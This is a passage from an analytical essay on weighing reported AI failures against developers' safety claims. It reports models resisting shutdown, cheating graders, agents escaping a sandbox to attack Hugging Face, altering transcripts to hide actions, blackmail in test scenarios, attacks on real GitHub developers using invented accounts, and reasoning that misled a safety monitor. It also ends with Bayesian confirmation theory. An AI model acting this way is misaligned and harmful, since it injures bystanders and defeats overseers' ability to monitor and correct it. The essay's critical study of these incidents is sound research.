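Thorstad considers this weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, because nothing important was at stake in the test, it was a single study of a single task, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. He also relies on DeepMind's finding that clearer instructions remove the behavior. But DeepMind tested Gemini, o3 and o4-mini, not Grok 4, which accounted for most of the remaining resistance. Seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3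 in 1,000, and the DeepMind team said that a larger sample might turn up some resistance.

People disagreed about how ambiguous the original instructions were. One critic compared the test to a math quiz in which the teacher says, "If someone comes to take your pen, let them." Few students would hide the pen. A member of the DeepMind team answered that an escape room was a better comparison. The problems were trivially easy and the shutdown notice was sudden and dramatic, so a player might well assume the goal was to get around it.

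Other critics accepted DeepMind's explanation but said that the explanation itself was cause for worry. In theory, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. These critics argued that a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its math problems is already following that reasoning, and that an instruction about shutdown won't stop it from removing other obstacles that nobody thought to mention. The DeepMind team replied that a goal taken from the user's instructions is very different from one the model has in every setting, because users can change their instructions. The team considered the behavior an accident risk and said that the test gave little evidence of models pursuing aims of their own.

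Both sides can be right because they are judging different claims. Palisade's runs refute the claim that o3 never disables a shutdown script after being told to allow shutdown, provided the claim covers artificial tests like this one. The runs are only weak evidence against the claim that o3 doesn't value its own survival above following its instructions. Even if DeepMind's explanation is right, they cast doubt on a third claim, that o3 obeys an ordinary user who asks it to allow a shutdown. Ordinary users write one instruction and don't test several versions to find one that works.

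Later results are mixed. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a Google DeepMind team had found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal, and that companies' real prompts almost never do. But a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz, which also left out such language, found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when the two models had a history of good relations. Pressure to finish a task can't explain that result, though anyone deciding whether it was misbehavior would still need to know what the instructions said about the other model's shutdown.

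### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of label can also change a measurement. The nonprofit METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

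| How METR counts runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving them out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

All three estimates come from the same runs, yet the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating runs wasn't a neutral choice, because it removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

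Suppose a developer had claimed that the model can't complete tasks that would take a skilled person more than 24 hours. Counting cheating as failure gives an estimate that fits the claim, though its interval extends past 24 hours. The estimates from the other two methods contradict it. Choosing between the methods requires deciding what the claim is for. If the claim is about whether a customer could give the model honest work of that length, cheating should count as failure. If it is about how much damage the model could do, cheating is partly evidence of skill, since a model that finds and exploits flaws in a test environment could exploit flaws elsewhere.

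METR concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR says that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post, but that their review didn't change its conclusions.

### What the Hugging Face agents were pursuing

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code in 41 worker processes on the company's production servers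 and downloaded four private code repositories.

The first accounts were fairly forgiving. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had described the models as acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". A Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's investigation said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

The reports published in August differ on what the agents were after. According to OpenAI, the agents were not trying to do the task as intended and "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to find answers. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate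 the flag for any task. But they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would read each transcript and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the calculated flags would have passed.

METR based its account on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. This was too much for people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the analysis. METR warns that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. This bias would make the agents look better than they were, so it is not a reason to doubt the unflattering findings.

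The attack fails all four standards, whichever account of the aim is correct. The instructions allowed only the specified vulnerability, so the attack fails the literal standard and breaks the written rules of the test. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The attack also harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

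Several mitigating facts help explain why the agents looked for another route. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI gave some agents enough computing budget to continue for days. Once they reached the board, they received requests from other agents, and OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with one another in certain settings. These facts don't excuse the agents' behavior, because an agent with an impossible task can report that it is impossible.

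The agents' reasoning weakens the excuse further. METR found that they recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it because it would help the board's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some also developed a way to hide their actions by making the transcript show one command while the system ran another. METR found such alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it reviewed. All the ones it found were small, obvious trials, though it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

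OpenAI reports little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. METR likewise found that the reasoning about altering transcripts was always directed at the scorer. But METR also describes an agent that used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository. The agent gave the change a false, harmless-sounding description, which anyone at Hugging Face who reviewed the change would have read.

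The explanation that the agents "were only trying to pass the test" supports the claim that they had no wish to damage Hugging Face, but not the claim that OpenAI's models stay out of computers they have no permission to enter. OpenAI also objects that these models were running without the safeguards on its products. That objection concerns the test conditions (assumption A5), which are also the main point of dispute about what Anthropic's Mythos 5 did in cyber tests.

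In September 2026 OpenAI said its agents had also made unexpected use of government websites, and that this was not a breach. "Breach" is a security term for getting past a protection without permission. An agent can avoid a breach and still break its instructions, for example by using a public website after its operator told it to stay offline. The word "unexpected" suggests OpenAI hadn't intended this use. To judge the incident by the other standards, one would need to know what OpenAI had told the agents and whether the agencies running the websites allow such use.

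### Intention, harm and concealment

METR writes that the agents "expressed great excitement" on finding the message board. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, published in July 2025, a year before the attack, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute warned against reading too much into such language. They compared research on AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee Nim would learn to talk in signs, but when he went through the recordings systematically, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

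Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in studies of AI. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, researchers counted an unexpected move as a possible hack because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also have been a bad move. Summerfield and colleagues do accept the finding that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of its games. In another study, a model wrote flattering comments about a company at its employer's request and later left out that request when asked to report unethical ones. The researchers called this deception, but the model may not have classed the request as unethical. Summerfield and colleagues would reserve the word for cases in which a model states something false despite having accurate information.

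They also argue that the story around a test can make ordinary behavior sound sinister. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If it wavers between the two, nobody is alarmed. A model that has to finish its problems and also allow a shutdown faces the same kind of conflict, but when it wavers, people cite the result as evidence that AI might escape human control.

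One could reply that harm doesn't depend on intention. Hugging Face had the same cleaning up to do whether the agents were scheming or had merely learned that cheating works. Summerfield and colleagues accept that a model able to do harm is a risk even if it has no tendency to, but consider the risk much smaller when the model is fully compliant, because people can tell it what to do. The shutdown tests mostly support this view, since clear instructions removed nearly all the resistance, but the Hugging Face incident doesn't, because the agents worked hard to get round a clear instruction about which vulnerability to use.

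Concealment also matters because a judge can establish it from records, without a theory of what goes on inside a model. If a transcript shows one command and the system ran another, the transcript is false. Concealment also counts against the explanation that the agent misunderstood its instructions, since an agent that thought an action was allowed would have little reason to hide it. The agents' reasoning text is further evidence against a misunderstanding, but Summerfield and colleagues caution that such text may reflect only part of the process that produces the behavior.

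Intention still matters for predicting the next failure. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. A clearer instruction may be enough if the model misread the original, but it may not help if training has rewarded the model for fooling graders, because the model will probably try to fool the next one too.

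### Checks before accepting or rejecting the label

When the developer blames an ambiguous instruction, the tester should clarify the instruction and rerun the test. DeepMind's experiment is a good model because it also included a version with no conflict between the two orders. But the successful wording changed both the priority of the shutdown and the way to comply with it, so the results don't show which change mattered. It is better to change one thing at a time and run each version equally often.

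If the behavior persists under clear instructions, the developer's explanation is wrong or incomplete. If it disappears, the developer has defended a claim about what the model pursues, but must limit any claim about what the model does to instructions as clear as those in the rerun. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat, so a rerun with clear instructions would be useful for GPT-5.6 Sol. It would add little in the Hugging Face case, where the instruction was clear from the start.

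To look for concealment, the judge compares the agent's account of its actions with records the agent couldn't alter, such as the logs of the system it acted on. Warning signs include deleted files, false descriptions and requests to other agents to keep quiet. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior. Finding no such signs is weaker evidence that nothing was concealed. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

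The judge should also ask whether the person in charge would have approved the action, knowing both how the agent did it and what it achieved. In the case of the changed time, that means asking whoever set the task whether they would have let the agent take over the machine. Other agents can't give this approval. When METR had an AI model review the false description at Hugging Face, the reviewer suggested that the behavior was less worrying because agents on the message board had agreed to it, but the code belonged to Hugging Face. The developer's approval isn't enough either when someone else owns the system, and a developer that approves the action only after the failure may be defending its claim.

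Whether the program of 12 June was misbehavior depends on who owns the computer. If the user owns it, the claim survives. If it belongs to a company that has never heard of the user, the failure counts against the claim, even if the user told the assistant they owned the computer. The assistant may have done what an honest owner would have wanted, but the developer's claim was about whether the user had permission, and in this case the user had none.

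## Checking whether the test conditions caused the failure

If a customer got the break-in program of 12 June through the ordinary website, the developer can't blame the test conditions, because there was no test. But many of the worst reported failures come from tests that a company or a government institute designed. A developer can then dispute assumption A5 by arguing that the setup caused behavior that would never arise in the circumstances the claim covers. The task may have been contrived, or impossible to complete honestly. Somebody may have misconfigured the software and left open a connection that the instructions described as closed. Or the model may have treated the situation as a simulation, where its actions could hurt no one.

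A fault in the test is a reason to keep the safety claim only if the behavior depended on the fault and the fault wouldn't occur where the claim applies. Customers often give agents impossible tasks, for example because a password has expired or a file no longer exists. An agent that breaks into a server when a test task is impossible may do the same when a customer's task is impossible.

A test can be sound or faulty whether or not the tester hopes for a failure. After several agents attacked real targets during tests in the summer of 2026, some people suspected AI companies of staging "rogue" behavior as marketing, or to win regulations that would hamper open-source rivals. In Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the idea that the companies set their models up to fail.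 Even if he were wrong, that would not show that the tests were faulty.

### The blackmail scenarios of 2025

Anthropic had models handle email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs in one version of the test, and that other companies' models often did the same.

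Critics objected that the scenario led the model toward blackmail. The testers had closed off gentler ways of preventing the shutdown and had placed the threat next to the secret, so a model trained on human stories may have written the expected next scene. Anthropic conceded that it had deliberately limited the options and said it knew of no such case in real use, but replied that the experiment was meant to test whether models would ever do such a thing. It had also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the situation was real. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was being tested. If the model had only been playing along with a story, we would expect the opposite.

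This reply is a good defense of the claim that the model can, and sometimes will, blackmail someone. It doesn't show how often an email assistant would do so in an actual office. The comparison also relies on the model's stated beliefs, and a year later Anthropic had to withdraw a diagnosis based on the same kind of evidence.

### The AISI incident and its control runs

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure how well models carry out cyberattacks. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from one of the networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI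 cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that, in the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent failed to reach its target by permitted means and then wrongly concluded that a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was connected to the target. The agent proposed a malicious change to the project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. When another GitHub user called the change malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing, then replaced the harmful code with a new version and claimed to have fixed a mistake.

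AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It hadn't told the agents to stay away from real people or to avoid deception. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that the prompt in some runs also mistakenly prohibited using the network that the intended solution required, so an agent could reasonably conclude that no permitted solution existed.

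AISI could check the explanation a developer would naturally give, that the faulty prompt was to blame, because the fault affected only some of the runs. It found that in some runs without the fault, agents behaved in the same way even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. The runs without the fault act as a control, the part of an experiment from which the suspected cause is missing. If agents had turned on outsiders only because the prompt left them no permitted solution, no agent with a sound prompt would have done so.

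The control doesn't show that the fault had no effect. AISI itself thinks that near-impossible tasks push models toward more transgressive solutions. Measuring the effect requires comparing the attack rates with and without the fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents attacked outsiders in 5 of 10 runs with the faulty prompt and in 4 of 33 runs with a sound one. The fault would have raised the rate about fourfold, but the model would still have attacked outsiders in about one in eight runs with the sound prompt.

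A control tests only the condition that differs between the groups. All the agents had a hard task, internet access and no classifiers, so these runs can't show whether an agent would have behaved the same way if any of those conditions had been different. The runs also weren't fully separate. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. If an agent with a sound prompt was acting on messages from an agent with a faulty one, the fault may have influenced the control runs too.

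The five models without incidents provide a second comparison. If each of their 44 runs had carried a 5 percent chance of such behavior, there would have been about a one in ten chance of seeing no incidents. These models are therefore probably less prone to it than Mythos 5, which misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs. That inference would be weaker if Mythos 5 had received more than its share of faulty prompts. XenoSpectrum reports that ten Mythos 5 runs had a faulty prompt, and that in seven of them the model tried to attack the forbidden network anyway. The attempts weren't harmful in themselves, because the testers had meant that network to be the target, but an explicit prohibition had failed to stop the model.

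Whether the missing classifiers matter depends on the safety claim. Anthropic says that Fable 5's safeguards would have blocked the behavior immediately. If so, the failure wouldn't refute a claim about Fable 5 with its safeguards, but it could still refute a claim about the weights. Testing without classifiers wasn't wholly artificial for Mythos 5 either, since *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions partners who use that model without cyber safeguards.

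AISI warned that it had seen a few events under very specific conditions and couldn't say how likely they were elsewhere. It was also unsure when the agent understood that its actions had real effects. At one point the agent wrote that it seemed more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it later treated the project's developers as part of the exercise.

### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

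Anthropic had already disclosed, on 30 July, that its models had broken into three real organizations during cyber tests in environments built by Irregular, a security company. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. It said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. Its evidence was that the models kept calling the internet a simulation in their written reasoning.

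By 31 August Anthropic had also blamed two problems with the models themselves, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It still partly blamed the setup, because a model told that it has no internet access has reason to doubt that what it sees is real.

On 9 September Anthropic published a full assessment, which covered a fourth incident it had since discovered. It now called the behavior misaligned, and said its earlier claims about Claude's beliefs were too strong because they were based on what Claude said it believed. It was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all apparently run by security companies that scan new packages for threats. One system leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter a real company's database.

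To test whether the model's mistake was reasonable, the researchers gave separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the original had received, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79 percent of the results as signs of a real system. In the incident itself, the model's output had clearly identified only 1 percent that way. The model could recognize the evidence, but it interpreted the same evidence differently in the middle of its task.

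The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88 percent of answers, but by the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero. The model was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that its answer was a private note that no operator would read. Anthropic cautions that the wording of the questions influenced the answers.

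More evidence came from replays. The researchers reran Mythos 5 many times from recorded points in the transcript after changing something it had seen.

| Change before the replay | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details | At the point where it was about to commit to the plan, said the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (45%) |
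| Added one line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Added a reminder of the permitted scope as the latest message | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of replays |

If the model had attacked only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, evidence against that belief should have made it attack less often. Instead, the evidence changed what the model wrote but not what it did, until the researchers made the evidence impossible to explain away. This doesn't prove that the model was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and attempts to read its internal state gave only weak hints of unspoken doubt. But a developer who claims that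 the model thought it was in a simulation needs more support than the model's own account.

That account also misled Anthropic's monitoring software, which uses another model to look for dangerous behavior in transcripts. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in this incident. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

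### Different blame for the same misconfiguration

The open internet connection was common to all four incidents, but the test conditions explain some of them better than others.

Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the organizers had included it in the exercise, because it was reachable from the test network and had almost the same name as the fictional target. In replays, the model engaged with the company's site about two-thirds of the time, even when it saw a registration record showing that the business was years old. A notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23 percent, mostly harmless reading, and an explicit message from the operator cut it to zero. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented this attack, which supports the developer's excuse. But the model almost never brought up permission on its own, and when the researchers asked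 who had authorized it to attack a real company, it always admitted that nobody had.

An internal research model was attacking a target machine that the test environment automatically shut down after 24 hours. The model went looking for it, convinced itself that it had reached a replica of the entire internet, and broke into another organization's system. When the researchers replayed the transcript with a permitted way to give up, the model abandoned the task every time within four turns of finding its target gone. In a separate incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. The lack of a working way to quit explains much of what followed in both cases, but not why neither model found out whose systems it was entering. A customer's software could also lack a working way to quit, so the problem isn't limited to tests.

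Replays keep the model the same and change the test conditions. Anthropic also kept the test the same and changed the model's training. It had removed some exercises from Mythos 5's training that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task, partly out of concern that they made the model lazy, and it now calls this a mistake. It then trained another copy with more of these exercises. In simulated tests, that copy scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, and Mythos 5 scored 4.1. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's production models attacked Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments where it could cheat did so in 38 percent of runs. If changing the training changes the behavior while the test stays the same, the test can't be the whole cause.

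### The October replays

On 23 October AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate analyses of the AISI incident. Anthropic replayed the transcript from a point before the attack on the GitHub project. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, against 0 to 13 percent for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. All four models started from the same recorded situation, including the misconfigurations and the failed attempts, so the situation alone wasn't enough to produce the attack.

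Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers edited the notes Mythos 5 kept for itself to warn that its actions could hurt real people, the rate at which it began the attack fell from 83 to 13 percent. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays, and in 5 percent when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this "momentum". The model's notes on its progress seemed to lead it to treat its approach as already justified.

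The drop to 13 percent gives the developer some support, because it suggests the model might not have started the attack if someone had pointed out the people involved. Lack of information is a much weaker excuse for what the model did after the attack began, because by then telling it about those people made almost no difference.

AISI, however, found that stating in the model's notes that the target was a real person did not reduce the rate of attack, and that Mythos 5 often acknowledged the harm and proceeded. The two findings may be compatible if a warning about harm works better than just a statement that the target is real, or if the teams made their edits at different points. Until someone tests both edits at the same point, a judge shouldn't treat the 13 percent as proof that a warning would have been enough.

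The organizations also disagree about why the newer models did better. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized an evaluation. People usually question assumption A5 to defend a safety claim against bad results, but the same doubt applies to good ones. A developer that dismisses failures because the model thought it was in a test can't also count clean results from models that may have thought the same.

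### What a replay cannot show

The replays started from one chosen point, after Mythos 5 had run out of permitted methods and settled on the wrong target. It attacked in 83 percent of them. The chance that it attacks an outsider during a whole cyber test also depends on how often a run reaches such a point. If only one run in 43 did, the model would make this kind of attack in about 2 percent of whole runs.

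The other models were given a history of decisions they hadn't made. Mythos 5.1 read Mythos 5's decisions, and may have found it easier to reject a plan it would never have formed. The history could also make bad behavior more likely, since a model may continue such behavior because it is already in the transcript. Anthropic says that replays of this kind aren't necessarily a reliable guide to how often a newer model would behave this way on its own.

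The replayed environment is also a reconstruction. In longer replays, a Claude model invented responses in place of real systems, and other models graded most of the outcomes. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates, because an overly strict grader would inflate the rates in every condition.

Repeated samples from one point don't show what happens over a long run either. The internal research model stopped attacking when it recognized a real company, which looked like good judgment. But when Anthropic replayed it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5 percent of cases. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time. If the same reasoning kept it going each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

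A replay can show that a warning changes the model's behavior without showing what the model believed before the warning. The researchers' edit may have corrected a false belief, made an inconvenient fact harder to ignore, or merely placed an instruction where the model gives it the most weight. The scope reminder that stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays lost more than half its effect within three turns, which best fits the last explanation.

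### Tests inside a complete simulation

Researchers can avoid the limits of replays by building a simulated environment and running each model in it from the beginning. Anthropic did this with a test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 percent of runs. Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. The software simulating the outside world was set up to actively elicit bad behavior, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

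Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only when they described the environment as simulated, which it was. A defender can argue that these runs are weak evidence of what the models would do to real people. The argument is weaker for Mythos 5. In 24 percent of its harmful runs, it took the infrastructure to be real but the people in it to be bots or actors. It had treated the GitHub developers in much the same way during the AISI incident, and they were real people.

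Anthropic also suggests why such mistakes might occur outside tests. Many training environments are simulations, so models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. If so, a model that failed a test because "it thought it was a simulation" would bring the same habit to ordinary work.

Anthropic considers the behavior in the original incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a cyberattack. But it found related behavior in simulated software engineering and data tasks that required crossing the boundary of a closed environment. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, tried to cross it in 70 percent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 percent, Opus 5 in 15 percent, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Models can therefore go out of bounds without being told to attack something, though possibly only when given an impossible task.

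Kumari reports that AISI noted other AI models also carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulated tests. These attacks reach a target through software it relies on. The results from other models make the behavior harder to dismiss as a quirk of Mythos 5, but a developer can again reply that the targets were fake.

Testers therefore face a trade-off. A test on the real internet can harm real people, but if the test is simulated, the model or its developer can correctly point out that nobody was at risk. After the July incident, AISI decided to run this type of cyber test without internet access until it has stricter controls. This was the responsible choice, but more of the evidence about such behavior will now come from tests in which a model would be right to suspect a simulation.

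### Misconfiguration as a complete explanation

Other developers have given explanations much like Anthropic's first one. During a test at Irregular, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hacked a real website whose name matched that of a company invented for the exercise, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration that gave internet access to models that had been told they had none, and said its model believed the website was part of the simulation. Meta said that a third party's testing error gave its Muse Spark 1.1 internet access in July, and that the model exploited a weakness in a real website and altered its database.

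These accounts explain how the models were able to reach outsiders, but they don't by themselves explain why a model that had reached a real website went on to attack it. To explain the attack, OpenAI relied on a statement about its model's beliefs, as Anthropic had in July. The statement may be correct, but the shared name alone doesn't establish what GPT-5.6 Sol believed, because Opus 4.7 had also attacked a company whose name nearly matched its target's, while recognizing that the company was real. OpenAI could support its explanation by replaying the transcript with clear evidence that the website belonged to a stranger. If the model stopped, the claim that it doesn't knowingly attack real companies would survive this incident.

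Meta's remedies also deal with the setup. The company said it would require independent checks that test environments are isolated, and would keep real companies out of its scenarios. These steps will protect bystanders, but if no real companies are attacked afterward, that won't be evidence that the models have stopped trying, because they may just have no real targets.

Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm, before they begin, that each challenge is solvable and the environment is sealed. It also wants them to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). The wording matters when judging a model that finds and uses a working connection. Doing so disobeys the instruction, but a model given only the description has found an error in the prompt and may doubt the rest of it.

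The coding assistant's developer could face the same dispute. Suppose a tester with a standard account asks the assistant to recover files from a stranger's server, after making sure that no permitted method would work, and the assistant replies with a break-in program. This failure counts against the claim, because the claim covers anything a person with a standard account can type, and customers sometimes ask for things that can't be done. Now suppose the tester instead runs the model in a scaffold that accidentally gives it internet access. The claim doesn't cover this test, because the claim specifies a command line without an internet connection. The tester could then send the same request through the website, enough times to detect a rare failure, to see whether the connection made a difference.

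## Dividing the blame with probabilities

Reruns and control runs rarely settle an assumption completely. The server log may be missing, or the tester may have run too few repeats to catch a rare failure, so the judge is fairly confident, but not certain, that the test was sound. Duhem's argument can't help here, because its conclusion is the same whether the tester checked the assumptions carefully or not at all. Bayesian philosophers of science treat a person's confidence in a statement as a probability, and use Bayes' theorem to work out how that probability should change given new evidence.

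### The standard formula

Let S be the safety claim, A the statement that all five assumptions hold, and *e* the failure that the tester reports. P(S) is the judge's probability for S before the report, which Bayesians call the prior. P(S | *e*), read as "the probability of S given *e*", is the probability after it, or the posterior. P(*e* | S) is the probability of such a report if S is true, and statisticians call it the likelihood of S. Bayes' theorem connects them:

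> P(S | *e*) = P(*e* | S) × P(S) / P(*e*)

If S and A are both true, the failure can't happen. So if S is true, the tester can report a failure only when some assumption is false:

> P(*e* | S) = P(not-A | S) × P(*e* | S and not-A)

The result is easier to use with odds, the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. Dividing Bayes' theorem for S by the same theorem for not-S removes P(*e*), which is hard to estimate, and leaves:

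> new odds of S = old odds of S × P(not-A | S) × [P(*e* | S and not-A) / P(*e* | not-S)]

P(not-A | S) is the probability, before the failure, that the test was flawed somewhere, assuming the claim is true. The fraction in brackets compares how well a flawed test explains the failure with how well a false claim explains it.

### Laplace, Adams and the Moon

The best-known use of this formula concerns the Moon, whose motion appeared to be slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted the effect, and scientists took this as a great triumph for Newton. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's calculation. With the mistake corrected, the theory no longer matched the observations, but scientists treated this as a minor embarrassment.

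Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, returns to this case, which he had first analyzed in 1979, to argue that the scientists were reasonable. The calculation relied on the auxiliary assumption that nothing, including tidal friction, was changing the Earth's rotation enough to make the Moon seem to speed up. Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the assumption a prior of 0.6, as his best guess at what a scientist of the time would have bet. If the assumption was true, Newton's theory could not explain the effect, and he judged that only about 2 percent of a scientist's belief in rival theories would have gone to ones that produced an effect of the right kind. If the assumption was false, Newton's theory and its rivals could explain the effect equally well.

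Mayo (1996) writes out the arithmetic in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, a chapter that criticizes Dorling. Let ε be the small probability of the observed result if Newton is wrong and the assumption is right. If the assumption is wrong, the probability is 50ε, whether or not Newton is right.

- If Newton is right, the result has probability 0.4 × 50ε = 20ε.
- If Newton is wrong, it has probability 0.6 × ε + 0.4 × 50ε = 20.6ε.

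The odds of Newton's theory therefore fall from 9 to 9 × 20/20.6, or about 8.7, which is a probability of 0.897. The probability of the assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

Newton's theory survived because its rivals could not explain the Moon's motion either. It did not need to start out more probable than the auxiliary assumption. When Dorling reversed the priors, giving the theory 0.6 and the assumption 0.9, the theory fell only to 0.56 and the assumption fell to 0.07. Gershman (2019) notes that psychologists commonly regard such resistance to refutation as a flaw in human reasoning, though blaming an auxiliary assumption also led astronomers to discover Neptune.

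Safety claims rarely have this protection. The rival to "the assistant never writes break-in programs" is "the assistant sometimes writes them", which explains a transcript containing such a program very well. Dorling draws a similar contrast with Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Rival theories led people to expect that living standards would rise. When they did, Marx's theory lost much of its credibility, and blaming an auxiliary assumption could not save it.

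### Strevens's measure of the refutation alone

In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that the standard solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution. He asks how much the probability of S should fall when we learn only that S and A are not both true.

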